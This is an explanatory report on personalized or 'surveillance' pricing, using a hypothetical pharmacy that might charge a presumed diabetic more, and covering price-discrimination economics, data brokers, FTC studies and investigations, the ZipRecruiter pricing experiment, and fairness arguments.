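# Price discrimination by inferred personal traits, and how to detect and prove it

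## What it means to price by inferred traits

Personalized pricing means setting or adjusting a price for a person or a small group by using data about them. Critics call it surveillance pricing, a term also used in several American statutes. Some of the data is factual, such as a delivery address or last week's order. The seller, or a firm supplying the seller, can also use those facts to guess a characteristic the customer never disclosed, such as income, pregnancy or illness. This guessed characteristic is an inferred trait, and the seller can use it to set or adjust the price.

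Suppose Ruth and Paul look at the same blood-glucose meter, which people with diabetes use to check their blood sugar, on the same pharmacy's website at about the same time. Ruth sees a price of 30 dollars. Paul, who has been buying sugar-free food from the pharmacy for months, sees 36. The pharmacy's software may have treated the food as a sign of diabetes and added six dollars because people with diabetes need a meter and will pay more for one. But the same two prices could also appear if the pharmacy raised the price for everybody between the two visits, was testing two prices on customers at random, or paid more to deliver to Paul's village.

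The example is hypothetical, but data brokers, which are firms that gather and resell personal data, were already making this kind of guess by 2014. That year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, published a study of nine brokers and reported that they were sorting people into categories tied to pregnancy, diabetes and high cholesterol (FTC, 2014). One category was "Diabetes Interest". According to Health Data Management's *FTC wants Congress to protect consumer health information*, the agency pointed out that a maker of sugar-free products could use that label to offer discounts, while an insurer could use it to mark the same person as a higher risk.

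The question became a practical one for investigators in 2026, because a ban has little force unless someone can show that a particular seller broke it. State legislators introduced more than 40 bills on surveillance and dynamic pricing that year, and Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey passed laws, according to *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from a privacy group and a consumer group. New Jersey's governor signed the state's ban on 23 July (ABC7 New York, *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey*, 2026). On 28 October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber, Instacart and Walmart, to hand over details of how they use personal data to set prices (Smalley, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, 2026). The orders request information and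 do not accuse anyone.

### Other reasons for two prices

Dynamic pricing means changing a price over time with demand, stock or competition, while keeping it the same for everyone at a given moment. Shoppers easily mistake it for personalized pricing. *Personalised Pricing* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who returns to an airline's site and finds that the ticket price has risen. The plane may have filled up, or the airline may have noticed her earlier visit and concluded that she is serious about buying. Statutory terms add to the confusion. Geoghegan and colleagues complain that Maryland's legislature banned surveillance pricing but called it "dynamic pricing", so anyone working from a statute has to check how it defines its terms.

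In a randomised price test, a seller shows customers different prices at random to measure how they respond. Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, two American advocacy organisations, found prices on the delivery service Instacart that differed by as much as 23% for an identical item, Grocery Dive reported. Instacart ended its experiments but denied that they were surveillance pricing. Years earlier, customers noticed that Amazon's DVD prices fell after they deleted their cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise a returning browser. Amazon similarly said that it had tested different prices without adjusting them to customers' demographics, and it refunded the people affected. The price drops alone could not show whether the prices were random or personalised, because a site can store either a customer's test group or a record of past purchases in a cookie.

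Some products also cost more to supply to one buyer than to another. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) sets insurance and credit apart because their prices have to vary with the person, whose risk is a large part of the cost. An insurer that charges someone with diabetes more for life cover may only be charging for the claims it expects to pay. Diabetes doesn't change the cost of supplying a glucose meter, so the meter is a clearer example than an insurance policy. Even in insurance, it is hard to separate pricing by risk from pricing by willingness to pay. Some insurers use hundreds or thousands of data points to estimate whether a customer will accept a higher premium without shopping around, a practice called price optimization. Insurers argue that all this data correlates with risk, but Geoghegan and colleagues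 object that insurers do not share enough of it for anyone to check.

### Price discrimination and willingness to pay

Economists use the term price discrimination neutrally, and they have had trouble defining it. The usual definition is selling the same product at different prices to different people. Varian (1987), in *Price Discrimination*, objects that different prices may only reflect different costs, such as transport, and that a seller who charges everyone the same delivered price may be discriminating against nearby buyers, who cost less to supply. He prefers the economist George Stigler's definition, under which a seller discriminates when its prices for similar goods are in different ratios to their marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. If the pharmacy pays 20 dollars to supply either customer with a meter, the ratios are 30/20 = 1.5 for Ruth and 36/20 = 1.8 for Paul,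 so the shop is discriminating. If delivery to Paul costs four dollars more, his ratio is 36/24 = 1.5, and the shop is not discriminating. An investigator who has only the two prices cannot tell which is the case.

The pharmacy would like to know each customer's willingness to pay, the most that person would pay before giving up the purchase. This is different from ability to pay. Need and desperation raise willingness to pay, so Paul may be poorer than Ruth and still accept a higher price.

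In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou sorted price discrimination into three degrees. A lecturer in a course from MIT OpenCourseWare grumbles that the degrees are in the wrong order, and it does help to rearrange them by how much the seller knows:

- In first-degree, or perfect, price discrimination the seller knows everything and charges each buyer exactly his or her willingness to pay. Take three buyers who would pay at most 30, 40 and 60 dollars for a meter that costs 20 to supply. Perfect discrimination earns the shop 70 dollars above cost, and the best single price earns it 40.
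- In third-degree price discrimination the seller knows something about the buyers and charges groups of them different prices. Student discounts are the familiar case, and course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list health status beside age and gender as a possible basis.
- In second-degree price discrimination the seller knows nothing about the individual and offers everyone the same menu, such as bulk discounts or basic and premium versions. The buyers sort themselves.

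If the pharmacy charged Paul the extra six dollars because of a guess about diabetes, that would be third-degree discrimination. The pharmacy would have grouped him without asking, whereas a student chooses to show a card. With enough data, sellers can make the groups very small. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius say online pricing could drift towards first-degree discrimination in this way, though they doubt that sellers will learn anyone's exact willingness to pay.

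Varian names three conditions that a seller needs: some market power, a way to sort customers, and a way to stop those who buy at a low price from reselling to the rest. Resale is hardly a threat for a meter, since few people would resell one for a margin of six dollars. Sorting is the difficult part, which is why sellers want so much data. Gonzaga (2018) explains in *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era*, a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that a firm observes only whether a visitor bought at the price on offer, and has to estimate willingness to pay from what it knows about the visitor. Gonzaga divides that knowledge into what people volunteer, what the firm observes and what it infers, and puts health status in the last group.

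The sugar-free food in Paul's basket is a proxy, a piece of data that carries information about a trait without naming it. A postcode can similarly be a proxy for income or ethnicity. Because of proxies, deleting a sensitive field from a database does little to stop prices from depending on that trait. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes how machine learning models pick out variables that correlate strongly with a protected trait and effectively reconstruct the trait from them. The pharmacy could truthfully state that it has no record of who has diabetes, and its prices could still follow the disease closely. The guess can also be wrong. Paul may be dieting or shopping for his mother, and he still pays the 36 dollars.

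### Why the buyer cannot see it

Paul sees only his own price, 36 dollars. The page doesn't show him what Ruth would pay, so he can't tell that his price is higher. Checking other shops would tell him whether this pharmacy is expensive, but not whether it charges him more than other customers. The FTC's proposed statement bases much of its legal argument on this point. Shoppers reasonably expect a product page to show everyone the same price, and those who don't know otherwise have no reason to try a private browsing window or a different retailer.

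Two friends who compare screens can still miss a price difference, because a shop can advertise one price to everyone and email each customer a different coupon. Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group, quotes an example from an earlier FTC study in which a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion on over-the-counter medicines because it infers that they will buy anyway. With a promotion like this, Ruth and Paul would both see 36 dollars on their screens, but only Ruth would get a coupon by email.

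Public surveys are therefore not much use for measuring how often this happens. When Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed 1,233 Dutch adults in 2016, 57% answered that they had never experienced online price discrimination and 4% that they experienced it often or very often, while 65% worried about not noticing price adjustments. Because people can fail to notice these adjustments, as the 65% feared, the first two figures measure suspicion more than experience.

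Regulators have had only slightly better information. In 2018 Gonzaga suggested that documented cases might be scarce either because firms were holding back for fear of a backlash or because they were personalizing prices and hiding it. FTC staff later obtained documents from six firms that supply pricing tools or advice to at least 250 clients. Their report gave only hypothetical examples, such as a shopper profiled as a new parent who sees higher prices for baby products, because, according to The Record, the agency may not reveal trade secrets. In August 2026 the FTC still described the extent of the practice as "not well understood".

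### The five claims

Accusing the pharmacy of charging Paul more because it guessed that he has diabetes involves five claims. Each has its own innocent explanation, and each explanation takes different evidence to rule out.

1. Prices differ for the same product. The innocent explanation is that Ruth and Paul were looking at different things: a meter with test strips and one without, two sellers on one marketplace, or a total that includes delivery and one that leaves it out. The site may also have steered Paul to a dearer model by listing it first, which is a real practice but a different one. The evidence is a matched record of both purchases up to the final payment page, with the product code, the seller, the fees and every discount.

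2. The difference follows the person, not time, stock or chance. Here dynamic pricing and randomized price tests are the rivals. Simultaneous visits, repeated over several days, deal with time and stock. Chance is harder to exclude, because a seller can keep a customer in the same test group for weeks, so a price that stays with Paul proves little. A pattern across many shoppers is much stronger evidence, as is the seller's own record of its random assignments.

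3. Personal data caused it. Something else may travel with the person. Perhaps buyers of sugar-free food tend to arrive through a comparison site to which the pharmacy quotes different prices. To exclude this, an investigator can build two customer accounts that are identical except for the purchase history and see whether the prices separate. The alternative is to find the inputs behind Paul's price in the seller's records. Either way the aim is the counterfactual price, which is what Paul would have seen had that one input been different.

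4. The data worked by revealing the trait. The same purchases might have moved the price for a reason unconnected with diabetes, for example by marking Paul as a loyal customer who seldom shops elsewhere. One check is whether other signs of diabetes raise the price too, while an equally long history of buying shampoo does not. Given data on a large number of customers, a statistician can go further. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes estimating how strongly the suspect variable is tied to the outcome, then adding the trait itself to the equation. If the variable's estimated effect shifts, it had been acting as a proxy. Showing that the seller's data could predict the trait is easier and proves less, since it establishes only that the seller could have used it that way.

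5. This breaks a rule. The innocent explanation is that the pricing is lawful, because no statute covers it, an exemption applies, or the seller told customers what it was doing. The evidence is the text of the rule and whatever facts that rule makes decisive. For the FTC, disclosure is usually the fact that counts. Its proposed statement acknowledges that Congress gave it no power to ban personalized pricing outright, and it lists practices that would raise concerns without adequate disclosure. One of them is charging a passenger more for a ride to a medical facility because data suggest a life-threatening condition.

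Price discrimination by inferred traits involves three claims that each need their own proof: prices vary, they depend on data about the customer, and the seller uses that data to infer a trait. *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013) reported repeatable price variation across online retailers, using data from volunteers and automated visits, but left linking those prices to users' personal information for future work. Around 2012, the website of the office-supply chain Staples charged less to visitors whose internet address placed them within 20 miles of a rival's shop, and customers on lower incomes paid more on average. Prices therefore depended on data about the visitor and correlated with income, but Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius read the income effect as an unintended by-product of where the rival shops stood. On this account, it would be wrong to conclude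 from the correlation that Staples was guessing its customers' incomes.

Some rules require proof of fewer of these claims. New York requires a seller to put a notice beside any price that an algorithm sets using the customer's personal data (Spivack 2026, *The Price is Right*). An investigator under that law has to show that Paul's data went into his price and that the notice was missing, but not that the pharmacy guessed he had diabetes.

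## How a pricing system turns personal data into a price

Where a rule does require proof of the guess, an investigator needs to know where in the seller's systems to look. The pharmacy collects data about Paul, infers something from it, estimates how he would respond to different prices, picks the price it expects to earn the most, and shows it to him. Several companies may share this work. A pharmacy could keep the purchase records itself, buy other data from a broker and rent its pricing software from a third firm, so the records that explain Paul's 36-dollar price may be in three different places.

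### Collecting the data

A shop's best source of personal data is usually its own sales records. Kroger, one of the largest American grocery chains, ties more than 95% of its transactions to a loyalty card, according to Consumer Reports' 2025 investigation *Inside Kroger's Secret Shopper Profiles*. The card links what would otherwise be an anonymous purchase, such as a basket of sugar-free food, to the customer's name, address, phone number and other purchases.

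Online sellers can record what people do as well as what they buy. The FTC (2025) staff study of firms that supply pricing tools to retailers describes web pixels, pieces of tracking code in a page. Pixels and similar tools can collect a visitor's IP address, device, browser and language setting. They can also record how far she scrolls, whether she highlights a product's name with the mouse, and how much of a video she watches. Staff suggested that a seller could infer financial sensitivity from small acts such as sorting a page from cheapest to most expensive.

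Other data comes from outside sources such as data brokers, which can gather it when people visit websites, buy from particular businesses, use social media or record a workout, according to a report by the Democratic members of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (Joint Economic Committee Minority, 2026). Some brokers have sold health data. Datamasters, a Texas broker, held contact details for 435,245 people listed as having Alzheimer's disease, according to PPC Land's *California data broker fined $45,000 for selling health condition lists*. Its prices started at $40 per thousand records with a minimum order of 5,000 names, so an order could cost as little as $200. The Record's *CPPA fines data broker selling lists of Alzheimer's patients* reported that Datamasters sold its health lists for targeted advertising, which is a different use from pricing. California's privacy regulator,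 CalPrivacy (2026), has since fined the firm and made it stop selling such lists of Californians.

The seller then has to work out which records belong to the same person. Some tools in the FTC study do this by linking all the records to a browser cookie or to the email address a shopper enters at checkout. As a result, what she taps on a touchscreen in the shop can affect the promotions she receives weeks or months later. FTC staff also noticed that retailers often feed their own customer data into a supplier's software instead of relying on the supplier's data. An investigator looking for the inputs to a price should therefore start with the retailer, even if another company's model calculated the price.

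### Guessing the trait

To guess who has diabetes, an analyst needs some customers she already knows have it, perhaps from a survey. She looks for purchases that are more common among them than among other customers and gives each purchase a weight. Then, for each remaining customer, she adds up the weights of the purchases that customer made. The system flags anyone whose total is above a cut-off.

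Such a system can find most of the ill people and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Take 1,000 customers, of whom 50 have diabetes. Suppose the system flags 80% of those who have the disease and 5% of those who don't:

- 80% of 50 is 40 people with diabetes.
- 5% of 950 is 47.5, or about 48 people without it.

The system has flagged about 88 people, of whom only 40, or 46%, have diabetes. The 5% error rate produces this many false flags because it applies to a healthy group 19 times as large as the ill one. If the system wrongly flagged only 1% of healthy customers, the flagged group would shrink to about 50 people, of whom 40 would be ill. A supplier that advertises "we find 80% of diabetics" leaves out the error rate among healthy customers, which matters most to the people it flags by mistake.

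Kroger's guesses about its shoppers can be badly wrong. Hazem Salem, a shopper in Oregon, used the state's privacy law to get his 62-page profile, and Consumer Reports reviewed it with him. It described him as a woman with a high school education, living in a two-person household on about $66,000 a year. He is a man with a college degree and a six-figure income, who works as an electrical engineer and lives in a family of three. The profile also rated his interest in cruises at six out of seven, though he has none. One profile can't establish an error rate, and an unusually inaccurate one may have been more likely to be published. The Record reported that Kroger's income estimates can differ markedly from reality, and that the chain also estimates how willing shoppers are to buy expensive brands.

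Kroger was right about one thing, that Salem is not a loyal customer. He buys most of his food at a cheaper rival, and Consumer Reports concluded that the "non-loyal" label probably costs him some of Kroger's best discounts. The company replied that it personalizes discounts, not prices, mostly on the basis of past purchases, and that it may use demographic or online behavioural data to decide who sees which offer. Under its privacy policy, Kroger may also make health-related inferences from a customer's shopping history where the law allows. Consumer Reports did not show that any such inference had changed a discount.

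### Pricing without a disease field

Many systems predict behaviour directly instead of inferring a trait first. The software produces a response score, which estimates whether Paul will still buy if the price goes up, rather than whether he has diabetes. The suppliers in the FTC study offered scores of this sort, including how loyal a shopper is, how much revenue she will bring in over time, and how likely she is to buy in the next month.

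Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026) describes a regulator's bulletin about a model that took account of whether a policyholder had ever complained. A complaint suggested that the customer would not accept a higher premium, so the insurer might charge that customer less than another with the same risk. The model did not infer anyone's income, age or health. The regulator considered the practice a breach of the laws against unfair discrimination, and Ohio, California and New York issued similar bulletins within about five months.

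A score that predicts how customers respond to price can still correlate closely with a disease. Suppose a pharmacy randomly tests two prices for blood-glucose test strips. Its software compares customers' purchase histories, finds that the higher price deters fewer of those who buy sugar-free food, and raises the price for them. Buying sugar-free food predicts what customers will pay largely because some of them are diabetic, so the disease affects the price even though the database has no field for it.

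If the pharmacy bought a broker's "Diabetes Interest" label and used it in pricing, an investigator should find the label among the model's inputs. If the pharmacy used a response score, the records may show only a number such as 0.72 and a list of several hundred inputs, most of them innocuous. A search for "diabetes" would find nothing, so the investigator would have to change the data on sugar-free purchases and see whether the price changed.

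### Estimating demand and choosing the price

Economists measure sensitivity to price by elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A 1% price rise loses about 3% of sales if the elasticity is 3 but only about 2% if it is 2, so the seller can profitably charge more when elasticity is lower.

The pharmacy can estimate elasticity from its random test. Say it offers the strips, which cost it 10 dollars a box, at 15 dollars to some customers and at 20 dollars to an equal number of others. It does this separately for customers who buy sugar-free food and for those who don't. These invented results would be typical of elasticities of 3 and 2:

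| Customers | Buyers at $15 | Buyers at $20 | Profit at $15 | Profit at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not buy sugar-free food | 100 | 42 | $500 | $420 |
| Buy sugar-free food | 100 | 56 | $500 | $560 |

The software calculates each group's elasticity by dividing the logarithm of the ratio of sales by the logarithm of the ratio of prices. For the first group that is ln(100/42) ÷ ln(20/15), or about 3. For the second it is ln(100/56) ÷ ln(20/15), or about 2. The pharmacy makes more profit from the first group at 15 dollars and from the second at 20 dollars.

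A formula gives the best price directly if elasticity, e, is the same at every price. Sales are then Q = A × p⁻ᵉ, where p is the price and A is a constant for the size of the market. With a unit cost of c, the profit is (p − c) × A × p⁻ᵉ. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = e × (p − c), and rearranging gives

p = c × e/(e − 1).

At a cost of 10 dollars, the best price is 10 × 3/2 = 15 dollars when e is 3, and 10 × 2/1 = 20 dollars when e is 2. The meters cost the pharmacy 20 dollars each, so under the same formula Ruth's price of 30 dollars implies an elasticity of 3 and Paul's price of 36 dollars implies 2.25. Stigler's definition compares ratios of price to cost, which are 1.5 for Ruth and 1.8 for Paul. These ratios are the values of e/(e − 1).

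Real pricing software is more complicated than the formula. Elasticity changes with the price, and the formula fails when e is 1 or less, because profit would then keep rising with the price. One purchase reveals little about a customer's elasticity, so the software also has to pool data from similar customers. Paul's price therefore depends on how other buyers of sugar-free food have behaved.

Illness could lower or raise a customer's elasticity. Someone who checks his blood sugar every day can't put off buying test strips as he might a kettle, and many meters accept only their own maker's strips. Being ill also takes up time and energy that he might have spent comparing shops. But regular buyers know what strips ought to cost, and an illness that cuts into someone's earnings gives him more reason to look for a bargain. The formula also uses the elasticity of the pharmacy's own sales, and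 Paul can buy his strips elsewhere. If three rivals nearby sell the same box, his elasticity could be high however badly he needs it. An investigator therefore can't assume that a system that detects diabetes will always charge diabetics more.

Errors in the guess also reduce its effect on the price. Of the 88 flagged customers, 46% are ill. Suppose that ill customers have an elasticity of 2 and healthy ones 3, and that both would buy equally often at 15 dollars. If the pharmacy treated all 88 as ill and charged them 20 dollars, it would earn about 3% less than by charging 15 dollars, because so many of the healthy customers would stop buying. Its best price for the mixed group is about 16.60 dollars, which earns only about 2% more than 15 dollars does.

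At that price, the 48 healthy people the system flagged by mistake see the same extra $1.60 as the 40 ill people it flagged correctly, while the ten ill people it missed see $15. On average, customers with diabetes would see a price about $1.28 above $15, and healthy customers about eight cents above. An investigator comparing the two groups would find a gap of $1.20, although the flag adds $1.60 to the price of each person flagged.

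A wrong guess may also go uncorrected. If Paul pays the 36 dollars for the meter, the system adds the sale to his history as evidence that people like him will pay that price, whether or not he is ill.

### Getting the price to the customer

In a physical shop everyone sees the same shelf label, so a seller can vary the price by neighbourhood but not by person. One FTC example is a tool that uses pooled sales of goods such as eggs or halal meat to set prices for a group of stores. Depending on the tool, prices may change monthly or every minute, and shops with electronic shelf labels can change them about as often as a website can. An app can also show each customer a different price. In Minnesota, journalists found that some prices in Target's app jumped when the customer entered the store's premises. Geoghegan and colleagues attribute this to an assumption that people already at the shop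 are less likely to look elsewhere.

Withholding a coupon can produce the same result as changing the price. The pharmacy could price test strips at $20 for everybody and email a 25% coupon to the customers it considers price-sensitive. They would pay $15 and Paul would pay $20, which are the two best prices from the formula. The pharmacy could then say, as Kroger does, that it doesn't personalize its prices. Geoghegan and colleagues quote a supplier that offers to help companies "avoid over-discounting customers who would have purchased anyway". They also cite a Washington Post writer who found that the more he shopped at Starbucks, the fewer discounts he got.

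Sellers can also charge people different amounts through fees. Instacart has ended its price experiments, but according to Geoghegan and colleagues, the fees it adds at the end of an order still differ between users and between orders. Comparing only product-page prices would miss these differences.

A seller can also charge everyone the same prices but change the order in which each person sees the products. The travel site Orbitz steered people using Apple devices towards more expensive hotels. If a pharmacy did something similar, Paul might see a 50-dollar meter first and Ruth a 30-dollar one, though either meter would cost them both the same. To detect this, an investigator has to save the whole page of results, not just the price of one item.

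### What the FTC found in suppliers' documents

Most of what the public knows about how these tools work comes from the FTC's January 2025 study. Staff read documents from Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, PROS, Bloomreach and Revionics, and sorted the tools into three kinds. Price targeting tools recommend or set prices, segmentation tools sort customers into groups, and ranking tools decide which products appear first. A retailer can combine them, for example by using a customer's segment to choose her search results. These companies' clients included grocers, clothing and department stores, health and beauty retailers, and online casinos.

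The study is good evidence of what the tools can do, what data they use and who buys them, but it contains much less about what happened to shoppers. In their own documents and marketing, several suppliers claimed that their tools raise a client's revenue by 2% to 5%, and several claimed margin gains of 1% to 4%. Margins can also grow because costs fall, so these claims don't establish that any customer paid more. Some suppliers objected to their tools being described as a way to set individual prices. The documents also didn't fully explain how the tools made some of their inferences, which is the step that matters most in a case about an inferred trait.

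The shoppers in the study's examples are all hypothetical. To illustrate what a tool could do, staff described a pharmacy that leaves regular customers out of a promotion. The pharmacy infers only that they will buy anyway, so the example doesn't involve a disease. Staff also invented the flood victim to whom a company advertises stress supplements.

The agency's publicity blurred this distinction. Its chair at the time, Lina Khan, said in the FTC press release that retailers "frequently use people's personal information to set targeted, tailored prices". The same release acknowledged that the paper contained only hypothetical examples, and the paper mostly describes what tools "can" or "could" do. Two of the five commissioners voted against publishing it. One of them, Ferguson (2025), criticized its use of hypothetical cases "rather than robust factual findings" in *Dissenting Statement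 of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. His main objection was to the timing, days before a change of president, but his description of the paper is accurate. An investigator can cite the study to show that a method is technically possible and on the market, but not as proof that any shop used it on a customer.

### Health predictions for sale

The sale of health predictions is much better documented than their use in pricing. In 2018 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported from an insurance industry conference where the data firm LexisNexis was promoting a product that predicted a person's medical costs from 442 non-medical attributes. The data included property records, bankruptcies, criminal records and neighbourhood safety. According to the company, people who move to a smaller home tend to have higher medical costs, as do those whose parents didn't finish high school. It said it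 had checked its scores against insurance claims, but it would not share its methods and had not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

LexisNexis insisted that insurers used the scores only to help patients get care and that its contracts prohibited using them to price insurance plans, but it would not provide a contract. It also cited three federal laws, then backed off when the reporter pointed out that they did not seem to apply. Meanwhile, Milliman, a large actuarial firm, was testing the scores. When asked whether Milliman was using them to price health plans, an employee replied, "There could be an opportunity", but said it was too early to tell. The insurer Aetna had merged a broker's data on hobbies and magazine subscriptions with its own patient records, but said it did not use this data in pricing.

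Suspicion was therefore reasonable, but ProPublica did not identify any premium that had risen because of a score. The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 also limits such increases by barring insurers from charging sick people more for individual and small group health plans, although the ban does not cover other kinds of insurance.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Companies are selling patient 'risk scores' to hospitals, insurers* summarised 2019 reporting on firms that use insurance claims, health records and housing records, without patients' consent, to score their risk of misusing opioids. LexisNexis still sells health-related data on nearly every adult in the United States. In a notice in *LexisNexis Social Drivers of Health Insights*, LexisNexis Risk Solutions warns that the data may contain errors and that buyers may not use the product to decide anyone's eligibility for credit, insurance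 or employment. The notice does not mention retail prices.

The life insurance industry is more open about this. The same company offers life insurers a single risk score that combines credit, property, driving history and professional licences, according to LOMA's *See risk more clearly with nonmedical data* (2025), a promotional piece from an insurance trade association. The score estimates what a customer will cost the insurer, so it is weak evidence of how a pharmacy might estimate what someone will pay for test strips.

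### Has anyone documented a price raised for an inferred disease?

There is no known documented case of a retailer raising a price because it inferred that a customer had a disease. In August 2026, Geoghegan and colleagues set out to collect every publicly reported example of surveillance pricing. Their briefing has the label "Diabetic Single Mom" on its cover, but none of its examples involves an inferred illness. The reported cases involve data such as location, past purchases, reading habits, and credit history. In one, a hotel room cost about $500 more for someone searching from the San Francisco area than for someone in Phoenix. In another, drivers with perfect records paid 115% more for car insurance because their credit was poor.

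The literature often discusses health-based pricing, but always as a possibility. The FTC uses a ride to a medical facility as an example of what might break the law. Spivack says a retailer could infer a health condition from the products someone views and offer discounts on that basis, but he doesn't name one that has.

The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that no seller prices by inferred disease. Shoppers can't see what a seller infers about them, and a seller that uses a response score may not know that its prices vary with a disease. Most outside tests have looked at traits that are easier to fake, such as location or device. But by the arithmetic above, a crude health flag would probably earn a retailer little, and a public scandal could cost it a great deal. Pricing by inferred disease therefore seems feasible but unproven, and the first solid case will probably come from a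 company's records.

The FTC's orders of October 2026 could produce such records. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that each of the nine companies has 45 days from receiving its order to document the inputs, tools and procedures behind its prices, and that the agency can go to federal court if one refuses. The agency has to protect trade secrets, so if one of the companies raises prices for people it believes to be ill, the public report may not name it.

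## Deciding whether a price difference is unfair

Suppose the records showed that a pharmacy had charged Paul six dollars more because it inferred that he had diabetes. People would still disagree about whether that was wrong, and why. One person might object that Paul paid more than Ruth, another that the pharmacy guessed at his health, and another that it took advantage of his need. An investigator has to know which objection is being made, because each requires a different calculation and the same prices can pass one test and fail another.

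### The arguments for and against

In the earlier example, three buyers would pay at most 30, 40 and 60 dollars for a meter that costs 20 to supply. At a single price of 40 dollars, the shop sells two meters, and the buyer who would pay only 30 goes without. If the shop can recognise him and offer him a meter for 28, it earns eight dollars more, he gets a meter and nobody else pays extra. But if the shop recognises the buyer who would pay 60 and charges her 58, it earns 18 dollars more, all of it from her. Her consumer surplus, the gap between the most she would pay and what she does pay, drops from 20 dollars to two.

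Defenders of personalized pricing stress that it can serve buyers who would otherwise go without. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that price-sensitive customers often have lower incomes, so discounts aimed at them can make outcomes more equal. It also argues that the practice increases competition, because a firm that can identify a rival's customers can offer them a discount to switch, which the rival then has to match.

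Critics focus on the buyer who is charged 58. The Capitol Forum's *How to Actually Ban Surveillance Pricing* argues that when everyone sees a different price, shoppers have no reference point for a fair one, and their surplus becomes the company's profit. This also weakens the argument about competition, since rivals can only keep a shop's prices down if customers can compare prices. Guariglia and Tsukayama (2026), in *San Francisco*, a post for the digital rights group EFF, add that sellers often rely on false data. They would oppose the practice even if it lowered prices, because it makes customers pay for their privacy.

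Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *Does everyone have a price?*, explain that price discrimination generally raises total welfare only if it substantially increases sales by reaching people the seller didn't serve before. Even then, customers with a high willingness to pay will probably be worse off.

### What happened at ZipRecruiter

The best evidence comes from *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), for which Dubé and Misra worked with ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service that charges employers a monthly fee. In 2015 the company quoted new business customers randomly chosen prices of up to $399. Dubé and Misra used the responses of nearly 7,900 of these customers, and 133 features from the registration form, to estimate how each customer would react to any price. They then calculated the most profitable single price and the most profitable personalized prices.

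| Pricing | Monthly price | Expected share who buy | Expected revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original price | $99 | 25% | $25.09 |
| Best single price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 |
| Personalized | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 |
| Personalized, capped at $499 | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 |

Personalized pricing raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price and by 86% over the original price. Compared with the best single price, it cut total consumer surplus by 25%, from about $95 per customer to $71. Customers lost about $24 each on average, while the company gained less than $8 per customer. The share who bought stayed at 12%, so personalized prices did not expand the market.

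The industry's favourite statistic also comes from this study. CCIA writes that more than 60% of consumers "actually pay less under personalization". In the model, 63% of customers got a price below $327, but that was the single price the model recommended. ZipRecruiter had been charging $99, and every personalized price in the model was higher than that. Dubé and Misra defend their comparison by arguing that a maturing company would be expected to raise its single price anyway. That is reasonable for isolating the effect of personalization, but it doesn't mean that 63% of customers' bills would have gone down.

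A second experiment tested the predictions on new customers, whom the company randomly assigned to $99, $249 or a personalized price capped at $499. Revenue per customer was $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59, respectively. The 10% advantage of personalized prices over $249 just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.069), so most of the proven gain came from raising the price for everybody. The cap made a large difference to customers, whose surplus with it fell by only 2% compared with a single price of $327, but by 11% compared with $249.

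Totals also give a dollar the same weight whoever gains it. When Dubé and Misra used averages that give more weight to customers with little surplus, personalized pricing without the cap scored 1% or 39% higher than the $327 price, depending on the amount of extra weight. The data can't show which average is right.

Restricting the seller's data did not reliably help customers. Dubé and Misra tried 62 combinations of permitted data, and all of them left customers with less total surplus than a single price would. The best combination preserved 87% of the single-price surplus. Customers did worse when the company could use only the job category than when it could also use three other kinds of information about the employer and the job. A rule that removes one field from a pricing model could therefore leave customers worse off. These results come from one company, ZipRecruiter, whose customers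 are businesses, so it would be rash to apply the percentages to people buying test strips.

### Need and ability to pay

The ZipRecruiter model tended to set lower prices for small firms with part-time staff and higher prices for larger firms offering generous benefits. Prices roughly followed ability to pay, as defenders of the practice would hope.

Illness may break the link between income and willingness to pay. A seller that detects a low income usually has a reason to charge less, because the customer has less to spend. If diabetes makes someone willing to pay more, the seller has a reason to charge him more even though he has no more money. The higher price doesn't expand the market either, since Paul would have bought the meter at 30 dollars. The pharmacy could use his extra six dollars to fund a discount for someone poorer, but it has no obligation to do so.

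The usual welfare measures don't capture much of this. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, cite earlier work noting that classical theory implicitly assumes everyone values money equally. On that assumption, Paul's six-dollar loss and the pharmacy's six-dollar gain cancel out. Calling the price unfair requires a further premise, such as that Paul is poorer than the pharmacy's owners, didn't choose to be ill, or can't walk away. Lawmakers already accept something like the last premise. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, most states have laws against price gouging in emergencies, where the seller may know nothing about the individual buyer.

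Personalized prices can also improve access to health care. Kallus and Zhou reanalysed a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection, at a random price between 100 and 1,000 kronor. Their model predicted that 24.2% of people on low incomes would buy at the most profitable single price, and 27.5% at personalized prices. Personalized prices raised predicted revenue by less than 2%. The predictions rest on answers to a hypothetical question, but they show how a seller and poorer patients could both gain. People whose other characteristics made them keener to be vaccinated would pay more under the same model, including frightened people if fear of the disease were one of those characteristics.

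### What people object to

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius also asked the 1,233 Dutch adults in their April 2016 survey what they thought of online price discrimination. More than 80% considered it unacceptable and unfair, and more than 72% favoured a ban. About 65% still found it unacceptable when it was described as a discount based on online behaviour. Answers were nearly the same whether the discount went to the respondent or to somebody else, so they don't seem to reflect simple self-interest.

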